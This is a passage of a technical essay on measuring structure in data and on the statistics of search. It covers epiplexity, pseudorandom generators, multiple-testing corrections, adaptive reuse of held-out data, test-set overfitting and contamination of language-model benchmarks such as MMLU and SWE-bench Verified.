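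Sophistication can also change with the description language. Suppose 540 of 1,000 labels are "yes". Naming the set of lists with exactly 540 takes 10 bits, and picking out the actual list from that set takes another 990. Naming the set of all lists takes 0 bits, and picking out the actual list takes 1,000. The totals are equal, so a language that shortens one of the descriptions by a single bit can switch the sophistication between 0 and 10 bits. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can alter the total, but the split between the two parts can change by far more than the total does.

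Finzi and colleagues raise a different objection, that nobody can prove a particular string has more than a few thousand bits of sophistication. This follows from Chaitin's theorem, because a string with high sophistication also has high Kolmogorov complexity. By comparison, the largest AI models store terabytes. Strings with high sophistication exist, but their best descriptions take longer to run than any computable function of their sophistication. Something can also look intricate but have little sophistication. For example, the swirls in two mixing fluids might follow from a few equations and a simple starting state, given enough computing time to work them out.

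### A million bits from a 256-bit seed

Pseudorandom data show most clearly what unlimited computing time changes. A common kind of generator uses a short secret seed as a key to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, then outputs the encrypted numbers end to end. Suppose the generator's program is 5,000 bits long and turns a 256-bit seed into a million-bit string.

The seed and program together describe the string in 5,256 bits, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny for its length. By the counting bound, the probability that coin flips would produce a string this compressible is below 2⁻⁹⁹⁴⁰⁰⁰. An observer with unlimited time could test every seed against the first 300 bits. The expected number of wrong seeds that fit is about 2²⁵⁶ ÷ 2³⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁴, so the observer would almost certainly identify the seed and could then predict the other 999,700 bits perfectly.

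A real observer cannot try all of the roughly 10⁷⁷ seeds. A computer that tested a billion billion per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. If the generator is secure, no cleverer method does much better in a realistic time.

| Observer | Structure | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computing time | about 5,000 bits (the generator) | 256 bits (the seed) |
| Realistic computing time, no seed | almost none | about 1,000,000 bits |

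Cryptographers call a program a *pseudorandom generator* if no efficient algorithm can tell its output from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than one over any such power. Because both terms describe what happens as the seed gets longer, security at one fixed seed length is a further assumption, based on the failure of known attacks.

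The test can be any efficient computation. Finzi and colleagues give the example of quicksort, a sorting program that makes random choices. If it ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom choices than with real coin flips, timing it would be a test that tells the two apart. Training a neural network on the first half of the string and scoring it on the second half is also a test. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that a generator passes all efficient tests exactly when no efficient program can guess the next bit of its output with noticeably better than even odds.

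This string has a very short description, but every rule that an efficient learner can find has an error near 50% on new bits. It therefore counts as structured under the compression view but not under the prediction view. The failed predictions would be evidence against those rules, but not evidence that the string has no rule. If someone publishes the seed, anyone can run the generator and quickly confirm the regularity.

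### What depends on one-way functions

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which an efficient program can compute but no efficient program can reverse for typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. A proof that one-way functions exist would show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Whether P ≠ NP has been an open question for more than fifty years.

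*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) reviews results showing that efficient prediction is possible on average exactly when one-way functions don't exist. Without one-way functions, an efficient learner could predict the sequences that most efficient programs produce about as well as anyone who knew the program. If one-way functions do exist, some short, fast programs produce sequences that no efficient learner can predict. Efficient prediction on average is also equivalent to being able to calculate, for most strings, a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only programs that finish within a time limit.

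Hirahara and Nanashima add a result that covers every efficient program, not just most of them. They assume that an efficient algorithm can estimate the time-limited complexity of any string well enough. Their learner splits the past data into "advice" and "context". It continues the context by giving more weight to continuations that short, fast programs produce from the advice. This weighting resembles Solomonoff's prior, but with a limit on the programs' running time.

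If a program of s bits generates the data, the learner needs a number of rounds proportional to s ÷ (ε²δ) to predict probabilities within ε of the true ones in at least a fraction 1 − δ of cases. For a 1,000-bit program with ε and δ both at 10%, that is about a million rounds, ignoring the constant. The learner's running time can grow as a power of t^(1/δ), where t is the program's running time, so a learner that is efficient in theory may still be too slow in practice.

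The learner's assumption is false if one-way functions exist, because an algorithm that could estimate time-limited complexity could distinguish pseudorandom strings from random ones. Most cryptographers expect that one-way functions exist. If modern encryption is secure, some data have rules that no realistic learner will find.

### Epiplexity

In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure of structure for observers with limited time. They call it *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity. It applies to a source of data, not to a single string. Let X be a whole data set drawn from the source. A model is a program P that gives a probability to every possible data set, and it must be able to do two things within T steps: draw a sample and calculate the probability of any data set it receives. Among these programs, P* is the one that minimises

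length of P + the average of log₂(1 ÷ P(X)).

This is Rissanen's two-part total with a time limit, averaged over the source. The first part, the *epiplexity* S(X), is the length of P*. The second part, the *time-bounded entropy* H(X), is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once P* is known. A conditional version describes the labels given the notes. If the greenhouse figures were averages over the source, and no other fast program gave a shorter total, the labels would have 20 bits of epiplexity and 475 bits of time-bounded entropy.

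Pseudorandom data counts as noise because a model must be able to calculate probabilities. The generator can produce a sample quickly, but calculating the probability of a given string would require finding a seed that produces it.

Simply adding a time limit to sophistication would not work. Its definition excludes the universal interpreter because the interpreter runs forever on some inputs. With a time limit, we can make the interpreter stop and print 0 when time runs out. It then halts on every input, so the definition allows it as a model, and every string again has the same small amount of structure.

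Finzi and colleagues prove that the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator has almost n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Their proof shows that a model that predicted the output well could be used as a test to distinguish it from random bits.

1. Take any efficient model P, and ask whether it describes a given string in n − t bits or fewer.
2. The model's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can pass. Coin flips pass with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ.
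3. The generator's output can pass only slightly more often, by at most its security margin ε. Otherwise the model would be an efficient way to tell the output from coin flips.
4. Adding up these probabilities for t = 1, 2, …, n shows that the model saves at most 1 + nε bits on average. For a million bits and an ε of one in a trillion, that is just over one bit.

A uniform model, which treats all strings as equally likely, has a small fixed length and encodes the data in n bits. No efficient model can shorten that encoding by more than about one bit, so the best model can't be much longer than the uniform one.

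Showing that anything has high epiplexity is harder. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the number of bits of data. The proof uses functions that look random to anyone without their key. A model that stores the key keeps the combined length of the model and the encoded data short. Each much shorter model works for only a negligible share of the keys, and there are too few such models to cover them all, so at least one key requires a longer model. The proof doesn't identify that key. The guaranteed growth is also slow, since log₂ n is about 20 for a million bits. Finzi and colleagues note that some natural data seem to have far more structure than this.

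### Measuring epiplexity from training curves

No one can search all fast programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between the network's *loss curve* and the curve's final level. The loss curve plots how many bits the network needs to encode each new *token* (a unit of the data) before training on it. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 1 bit over the first million tokens and then stays there. The estimate is ½ × 1,000,000 × 1, or 500,000 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily to 1 bit over the first thousand tokens, the estimate is 500 bits. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero.

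This method is heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on anything. It also doesn't show that the implied description of the network can be decoded in time. A more careful method trains a "student" network on data sampled from a "teacher" network, and counts only the bits needed to correct the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This gives an explicit description of the student, but takes two to ten times as long. The heuristic estimate is usually several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

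The clearest measurements come from elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Transformers were trained to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps later.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
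|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, partly predictable | Medium | High |

The three programs that generated the data are almost identical in length, and an unlimited observer could predict all three perfectly by running them.

More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure. In another experiment with rule 54, some networks had to predict the state 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out every fourth state along the way. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their estimated epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Past a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and the estimate dropped. The step-by-step networks had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, while the direct networks had learned many facts about the shapes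 that rule 54 produces and how they collide.

A predictor may need structure that the data's own source never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about predicting the murderer's name at the end of a detective story. A model has to work out the name from the clues, whereas the author could choose the murderer first. They imitated this by running rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hiding up to five of the starting cells. With h cells hidden, the network's loss settled at h bits, the best possible value. The training needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, and the estimated epiplexity grew too.

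A model that predicts well may therefore contain much that is not in the rule behind the data. This is a reason not to infer the rule claim from low error alone, or to assume that a model without the short rule has learned nothing real.

### Measurements on games, text and images

The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of online chess games, with either the moves or the final board written first. It is easy to work out the board from the moves, but much harder to infer the moves from the board. The board-first order had a higher time-bounded entropy and, once the networks had enough computing power, a higher epiplexity.

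The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter versions further on two new tasks, with 50,000 examples for each. The two versions did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first version was clearly better at judging which player had the advantage and by how much. That fits the idea that it had learned more about chess positions, although the evidence is one comparison between two data formats.

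Another comparison used networks of up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small greyscale photographs. Text had the most epiplexity and the photographs had the least. The photographs contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was unpredictable pixel detail. In all three cases, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

Estimates for larger data sets come from extrapolating published formulas that relate loss to network size and the amount of training data. For a trillion tokens of text and ever larger networks, the extrapolation gives about 90 billion bits of epiplexity, or 11 gigabytes, which is about 3% of the total. For a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images, it gives about 5 billion bits. These numbers use the simpler estimation method, which gives larger values, so the ranking of text above images is more reliable than the amounts.

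The researchers say the estimates could be wrong because they used a single type of network, imperfect training settings and few training runs. They think none of these is likely to reverse a large difference between data sets. But finding a good network puts an upper limit only on the total description length, not on the epiplexity. A better program might give a shorter total with a much smaller rule part, as the step-by-step networks did for rule 54.

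### What epiplexity doesn't establish

Finzi and colleagues state that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on any given new task, because it measures how much structure a model has absorbed, whether or not that structure is relevant to the task. They suggest using epiplexity to choose training data. To support this, they re-examined a published method that favours data on which the loss is falling fastest. A 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained with that method had done better on new tasks than one trained on an ordinary mixture, and the data it was trained on also had a higher estimated epiplexity. This is a correlation, and the method came close to selecting for epiplexity itself.

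Even with a time limit, the split between structure and noise remains partly arbitrary. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of tray, and a fixed table, originally filled in by coin flips, gives the label for each kind. The grower has 20,000 trays, which include every kind. One efficient program stores the table as part of its rule, which takes about 1,000 bits, and needs no further bits for the labels. Another has a very short rule that guesses each kind's label when it first appears and then stores it, so it needs 1,000 bits for the labels. The two totals are almost the same, so a few bits of programming overhead determine whether the source has about 1,000 bits of epiplexity or almost none. If the program with the stored table has the smaller total, the measure counts a list of arbitrary facts as structure.

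In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) makes the measure more specific and applies it to markets, where a price series may look random to one investor but contain usable patterns for another with more data or faster computers. He argues that the amount of structure depends on how the investor represents the data, what she wants to predict and how much computing power she has. He considers profit to depend on how many bits a model saves, compared with a benchmark, in describing a chosen target such as next month's return, after subtracting the bits needed to describe the model itself.

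This excludes irrelevant structure, since a pattern counts only if it helps predict the target. But the investor must choose the target, the benchmark and the representation before she can measure anything. The paper is theoretical, and it lists changing markets and the abuse of representations among its limitations. An investor who tries many representations and reports the best has the same problem as the grower who tried a million rules.

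### Noticing a pattern and learning it

For an observer with limited time, noticing that labels follow some rule is closely connected to being able to learn the rule. The step from learning to noticing is simple. If an efficient learner can learn every rule in a class, the grower can train it on half her trays and test it on the rest. A low error on the test trays shows that the labels are not coin flips.

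Salil Vadhan proved the converse in *On Learning vs. Refutation* (2017). If an efficient test can distinguish labels set by any rule in the class from coin flips, whatever the source of the cases, then an efficient learner can learn the class. Such a test takes m labelled trays and outputs "rule" at least two-thirds of the time when a rule from the class set the labels, and at most one-third of the time when coin flips did.

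1. Start with m coin-flip labels and replace them one at a time with true labels. The chance that the test answers "rule" rises by at least a third over m replacements, so at least one replacement raises it by 1/(3m) or more.
2. Put a new tray, whose label is unknown, in that position. Give the trays before it their true labels and the trays after it coin-flip labels.
3. Guess the new tray's label with a coin flip and run the test. If the answer is "rule", keep the guess, and otherwise switch it. The result is right with a probability of at least ½ + 1/(3m).
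4. For 1,000 trays this is only about 50.03%. But a technique called *boosting* can combine many weak predictors into an accurate one, by training each of them with more weight on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. The reweighting changes the source, which is why the test has to work for every source.

In *Improper Learning by Refuting* (2018), Kothari and Livni independently proved a similar equivalence for noisy labels, which agree with a rule more often than chance but not always. The number of cases an efficient test needs largely determines the number an efficient learner needs.

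These results hold up to polynomial factors, so they don't conflict with Kong and Valiant's finding that about √d cases can be enough to detect a linear signal when learning it takes about d. The results rule out a much larger gap, where an efficient test could recognise a whole class of rules that no efficient learner could learn. They also concern tests that work for the entire class, so a grower may still notice one pattern in one data set without having a general method for finding others like it.

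More data doesn't help a learner that lacks the computing power to detect the pattern. Suppose each rule in a class applies a secure pseudorandom function with a different 256-bit key to the grower's notes. If coin flips set the labels of 300 different trays, the probability that any of the 2²⁵⁶ rules fits them all is at most 2⁻⁴⁴, or less than one in 17 trillion. A learner with unlimited time can therefore tell from 300 trays whether a rule from the class produced the labels, but an efficient learner can't tell however many trays it examines.

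### Patterns hidden among a million people

In these examples, someone designed the rule to be hard to find. The *planted clique* problem suggests that simple patterns can also be too hard to find. Among a million people, a coin flip decides whether each pair know each other. Someone may then secretly choose 100 people and make them all acquainted with one another. The task is to tell whether anyone did so.

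A learner with unlimited time could find the group by exhaustive search and be all but certain that chance didn't produce it. Naming the 100 people takes about 1,470 bits and saves one bit for each of the 4,950 pairs among them. By the counting argument, the probability that coin flips would produce such a group anywhere is below 2⁻³⁴⁰⁰.

An exhaustive search for the planted group of 100 is infeasible, because even checking every group of 40 people, which would be enough to reveal it, means checking about 10¹⁹² groups. Counting acquaintances doesn't work either, because each person knows about 500,000 others, with a standard deviation of 500, and membership adds only about 50. If the group had 5,000 members, each would gain about 2,500 acquaintances and most would stand out. The best known efficient methods work for groups of about √n members, which is 1,000 for a million people. Nobody has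 an efficient method for much smaller groups, and many computer scientists conjecture that none exists. But once somebody names the 100 people, anyone can confirm that they all know each other by checking 4,950 pairs.

Statisticians face similar gaps with ordinary data. Finzi and colleagues cite work by Berthet and Rigollet on detecting whether a few out of a great many measurements vary together. Slow methods can do this with as few cases as any method could. Under a standard assumption about which problems are hard, every efficient method needs more cases. Here the learner can make up for limited computing power by collecting more data.

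Limited memory can have a similar effect, and in one case this has been proved without relying on unproved assumptions. Suppose each case shows the positions of n switches, with a label recording whether an odd number of the switches in some unknown subset are on. A learner can treat each case as an equation and solve for the subset after slightly more than n cases, but this method stores about n² bits. For 1,000 switches, that means about a million bits of memory and little more than 1,000 cases. Ran Raz proved in work published in 2018 that a learner with much less than n² bits of memory needs exponentially many cases.

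## How much searching and reusing data weakens the evidence

Suppose one grower wrote down the window rule before she looked at her twenty trays, and another found the same rule by searching a million candidate rules. Theorists disagree about whether the second grower has weaker evidence.

Her search weakens the evidence because it would probably have found a perfect rule even if the labels had come from coin flips. This is so even though the labels are about a million times (2²⁰) more probable if the rule is true than if they came from coin flips, regardless of who thought of the rule or when.

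A defender of the prior-assumptions view can accept both points. On that view, a perfect fit multiplies the odds on a rule by about a million, whether or not a search found the rule, so the final odds depend on the starting odds. Windows affect warmth, so the window rule might start at a thousand to one against and end at a thousand to one in favour. A rule about the number of letters on the seed packet might start at a billion to one against and still be a thousand to one against after a perfect fit. Searches mostly turn up implausible rules like this one, because there are so many of them.

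A p-value doesn't include starting odds, so a statistician corrects for the search by counting the rules. For a fixed list of a million equally plausible rules, the correction is about the same on every approach: multiplying the p-value by a million, dividing the starting odds by a million, or adding twenty bits to the description. The approaches disagree seriously when nobody knows how long the list is.

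### Correcting for a fixed list

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of hypotheses tried. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. For a rule that fits all twenty labels, the correction gives these results:

| Rules tried | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|
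| 1 | about 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 52,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% |

So a perfect rule from a list of a thousand is still good evidence against coin flips. The 95% for a million rules is an upper limit that holds however much the rules overlap, so it is higher than the 61% for independent rules.

More data can offset a wider search. Each extra tray halves the chance that a worthless rule fits, so the grower needs only one more tray each time she doubles the number of rules. With forty trays, a perfect rule from the same list of a million would have a corrected p-value of about one in a million.

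Bonferroni's correction is strict for someone who tests many hypotheses and expects several to be true. If she tests 1,000 conditions, each one needs a p-value below 0.005%. In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, the expected share of her announced findings that are false. She ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank × 5% ÷ 1,000. She announces the finding with that p-value and all those ranked before it. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of her announced findings will be false. Like Bonferroni's correction, this method needs the full list of hypotheses.

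### Why the number tried is often unknown

People often test hypotheses without noticing. Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration*, point out that software for exploring data lets users test many hypotheses with a few clicks. A grower who glances at a chart of sprouting rates on twelve shelves and picks out the pair that differs most has compared 66 pairs. Zhao and colleagues argue that existing methods for controlling false discoveries don't apply directly to this work. Benjamini and Hochberg's method, for example, ranks all the p-values together, but someone exploring data wants an answer after each click.

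Even a single analysis can involve a hidden search. Suppose the grower has to make five decisions with two options each, such as whether "sprouted" means within seven days or ten, and whether to exclude mouldy trays. Together they allow 32 possible analyses. If she made the decisions after seeing the labels, she should count all the analyses she might have chosen, even though she ran only one.

Other people's attempts also weaken the evidence. If twenty teams each test a worthless rule on their own data at the 5% level, the chance that at least one of them gets a positive result is 64%. A reader who sees only that team's report can't correct for the other nineteen tests. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) gives data-science competitions as an extreme case, because hundreds of people repeatedly check their work against the same data.

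### How repeated questions fit the noise

A held-out test makes counting unnecessary only if the grower uses her test trays once. If she uses one result to decide what to test next, which statisticians call *adaptive* reuse, her later rules depend on the test trays, even if she never looks at their labels.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the effect by simulating an analyst. They created 20,000 cases, gave each one 10,000 random measurements and a coin-flip label, and split them into a training half and a held-out half. No classifier can average more than 50% accuracy on new cases from this source.

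1. She calculated how strongly each measurement correlated with the labels, once in each half. All these correlations were noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01.
2. She kept a measurement only if its two correlations had the same sign and both were larger than 0.01. This looks careful, because the held-out data confirm every choice. But about 32% of noise correlations are that large, so about 0.32 × 0.32 × ½, or 5%, of the measurements pass by luck. That is about 500 of them.
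3. She combined 500 measurements into one classifier by adding them up, after reversing the sign of those with negative correlations.
4. She tested the classifier on the held-out half.

The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out half. On fresh data it did no better than a coin flip.

A short calculation reproduces the 63%. Step 2 removed every measurement that pointed the wrong way in the held-out half, and those left have an average correlation there of about 0.015. Each alone would classify only about 50.6% of the held-out cases correctly. Adding 500 of them shifts the mean of the sum in the right direction by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.5, while the standard deviation of the sum is √500, or about 22. The sum is therefore centred about a third of a standard deviation on the right side of zero, so it has the right sign about 63% of the time.

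With 10,000 held-out cases, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one rule fixed beforehand and only about 2.5 points for a fixed list of 10,001. The analyst checked 10,000 measurements and one classifier, yet her accuracy estimate was wrong by 13 points. The correction for a fixed list fails here because she used the held-out data to help choose the measurements in her classifier. A gap between training and held-out scores usually warns of this kind of error, but the classifier also scored over 63% on the training half. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation wouldn't have helped, because she would still have used the same data to choose the measurements and test the result.

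*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares the errors in test scores for models fixed in advance and models chosen adaptively, using earlier scores from the same test. With k models and n test cases, the largest error is on the order of √(log k ÷ n) for models fixed in advance and can be on the order of √(k ÷ n) for models chosen adaptively. For 1,000 models and 10,000 cases, ignoring constant factors, these errors are about 2.6 and 32 percentage points.

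### Limiting what the analyst learns

How much reuse weakens the evidence depends on how much information about the held-out data reaches the analyst. Suppose the grower has received only ten yes-or-no answers about her test trays. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so whatever method she uses to choose her next rule, she could have arrived at no more than 1,024 rules. She can treat these as a fixed list and multiply by 1,024 the probability that a single rule would do as well by chance. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. The compression view corrects for searching in a similar way, but it counts the bits in the rule instead of the bits she received.

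If nearly all the answers are the same, she learns even less. For example, a program might check each rule against the held-out data, reply only "pass" or "fail", and shut down after the third "fail". A thousand replies then have about 167 million possible sequences, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ without the limit on failures. With 10,000 test cases, the margin for the thousandth rule would be about 3.4 points, only 2 points wider than the 1.4-point margin for the first.

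The main remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose, *Thresholdout*, also adds random noise. The analyst can do what she likes with the training data, but she can reach the held-out data only through a program, which works like this:

1. She submits a rule, and the program calculates its score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some noise, she gets the training score back. She already knew that score, so she learns only that the held-out data roughly agree.
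3. If they differ by more, she gets the held-out score with noise added, and the program deducts one from her budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise ensures that removing any single case from the held-out set barely changes how likely each answer is. Researchers developed this property, called *differential privacy*, to protect people whose records are in a database. It helps here because an analyst who can hardly detect any individual case can't fit her rules to the quirks of those cases.

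In the simulation with coin-flip labels, Thresholdout kept the analyst from fitting the held-out data. In a second simulation, where 20 of the measurements were related to the labels, she still found a good classifier.

This method makes the answers less precise. In the simulation, they could be wrong by up to four points, because the program returns the training score whenever it is that close to the held-out score. The analyst also can't inspect the held-out cases to find out why a rule failed. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of failed checks grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are very large. To answer 1,000 questions to within five points, with a limit of ten failed checks and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 70 million held-out cases. A list of 1,000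 questions fixed in advance would need about 2,100. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend the proof's values for direct use, and they ran the simulation with less noise than the proof requires, so it illustrates the method without the proof's guarantee.

### The limit for efficient methods

Hardt and Ullman asked whether any other method could do much better. In their setting, a method is given a sample of n cases from an unknown source and answers questions of the form "what share of all cases from this source has this property?" If the analyst fixes her questions in advance, the method can report the share in the sample, and nearly all the answers will be accurate even if the number of questions is almost exponential in n. If each question can depend on earlier answers, they proved that no efficient method can stay accurate for slightly more than n³ questions. *Interactive Fingerprinting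 Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to the order of n². Efficient methods exist that answer nearly that many questions, so there is little room for improvement.

Both results assume that one-way functions exist and that the cases are detailed enough. If there were only eight kinds of tray and the grower had a thousand trays, her sample would closely match the source on every possible question. Steinke and Ullman prove the same limit without any cryptographic assumption, even for methods with unlimited computing time, when each case has on the order of n² features. Hardt and Ullman mention genetic studies, which often have a few hundred patients and millions of positions in the genome.

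The proof constructs an analyst who works out which cases are in the sample. She uses *fingerprinting codes*, which were invented to catch people who leak films. A distributor marks every customer's copy differently, so that even if several customers mix their copies, the marks in the leaked version identify at least one of them. Here the questions serve as the marks. An accurate method has to rely on the cases it holds, so its answers gradually reveal which cases those are. The analyst encrypts her questions, using one-way functions, so that the method can't learn anything from how they apply to other cases. Once she has identified nearly the whole sample, she can ask what share of all cases belongs to it. The true answer is close to zero, but the estimate from the sample is close to 100%.

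This analyst knows the true source and is trying to make the method fail. Hardt and Ullman take their theorem as a sign that preventing false discoveries in collaborative science may be inherently difficult. The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee accurate answers to every possible analyst, but experiments are needed to find out how far ordinary researchers go wrong.

### Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle competitions

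By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost ten years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both, following the original instructions as closely as they could. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and 10,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

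Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random sampling could explain only one or two points of the drop. The rest must have come from fitting the old test sets or from some difference between the old and new images.

The pattern across models counts against the first explanation. If it were correct, later models should have lost more accuracy, because they had more opportunity to fit the old test sets, but their scores generally fell less. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the models' ranking barely changed.

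Recht and colleagues also found that small choices about which images to include had large effects on accuracy. They asked paid workers to pick the images that showed a given object, then built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool. Accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test set when workers had picked the new images about as often as the original ones, and 2.1 points higher when the new set contained the most frequently picked images. The labels were correct in both new sets.

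Reuse could still have inflated scores on the old test sets, because raising every model's score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed a second test set from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years, and they didn't know of one.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, randomly splits each test set into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the competition, and a hidden private part, which determines the winner. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

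The competitions showed little overfitting. In most of the 34 scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive. Five had larger gaps, but one of these had improperly split data and the other four had very little test data. The most popular competition had about 35,000 submissions scored on 249,000 public test cases. The worst-case rate, ignoring constants, allows its public scores to be wrong by 38 points, yet even the top submissions had public scores that closely matched their private ones. In another competition, more than 24,000 submissions were scored on only 3,171 public cases, and the best of them tended to score slightly higher on the private cases.

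In a stricter test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce each gap between public and private scores. They did find too many improbably large gaps in most of the four largest competitions, especially among the top 10% of submissions. The excess may reflect mild overfitting, but the calculation treated submissions as independent when many were probably similar. With 200,000 test cases, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases.

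Researchers have offered several explanations for why the damage was so small:

- Models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When two models agree that often, they benefit from mostly the same luck, so trying both is less like having two chances.
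- Developers may learn little from each test. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proved that scores stay accurate for longer if people pay attention only to improvements on the previous best.
- Standard training methods may produce only a narrow range of models, few of which fit the test set much better than they fit new cases.
- Having many categories may make a test set harder to fit by chance.

None of these is established as the main cause. Model similarity alone let Mania and colleagues certify about four times as many models on ImageNet, up from 257,000. They got much larger gains only with a further assumption, and these figures are for models chosen in advance. The 2019 evidence also covers only people who didn't train their models on the test labels.

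### Language models that may have seen the test

Developers train language models on large amounts of internet text, which may include test questions and their answers. This problem is called *contamination*. Adjusting for the number of attempts can't correct for contamination, because a question the model trained on was never held out.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The study tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in three ways, each with a serious weakness.

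To check for contamination, researchers searched the web for 513 of the test questions. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% were flagged. But a question can be online without being in a model's training data. The researchers then multiplied accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4, and estimated that contamination adds about four points to accuracy. They didn't measure whether the models did better on the flagged questions.

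They then had GPT-4o reword 100 questions so that the text described key terms indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. This might be because models had memorised the original wording, but rewording can also make a question harder or introduce mistakes. The size of the drop is also unclear, because the paper's breakdown of the same results by subject gives an average of 66.0% for the original questions, which would make the drop 11.5 points instead of 7.

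Finally, they hid part of each question and asked the models to fill it in. The models recovered enough for the researchers to flag 72.5% of questions on average. One version hid a single word of the question, and five of the six models restored it exactly at least half the time. The researchers compared this with random guessing from a whole vocabulary, but someone who knows the subject can often work out a missing word. Reproducing the exact wording of a hidden wrong answer is harder, and the models did so 14% of the time. This is better evidence of contamination, although some sets of answers follow an obvious pattern.

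The sixth model, DeepSeek-R1, never restored a hidden word and answered 29% of the original questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar see this as a distinctive kind of memorisation, but a fault in how their software read the model's answers seems more likely. Running the same tests on newly written questions would have shown how often models succeed without having seen the text.

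### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A score can mislead for reasons other than contamination. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on problems people reported in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier one, and it became a standard measure of progress. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro.

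The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of all 500 tasks, had faulty tests that could reject a working fix. If the faulty tests rejected every fix written without seeing the expected answers, a perfect programmer working that way would score about 83.6%, less than three points above the best model at the time.

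OpenAI named training on the solutions as the second main problem. The two problems make each other worse, because a model that has seen the official fix may reproduce details that a faulty test requires. A higher score near the top of the scale could therefore reflect exposure to the solutions rather than skill.

The audit has limits too. OpenAI chose tasks that models failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other tasks. Some of those may have the opposite fault and accept fixes that don't work. OpenAI also sells models that compete on this benchmark. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI uses only 484 of the tasks, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software models use to attempt them. Scores from different evaluators or dates can therefore come from different tests.

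### Publishing only the best attempt

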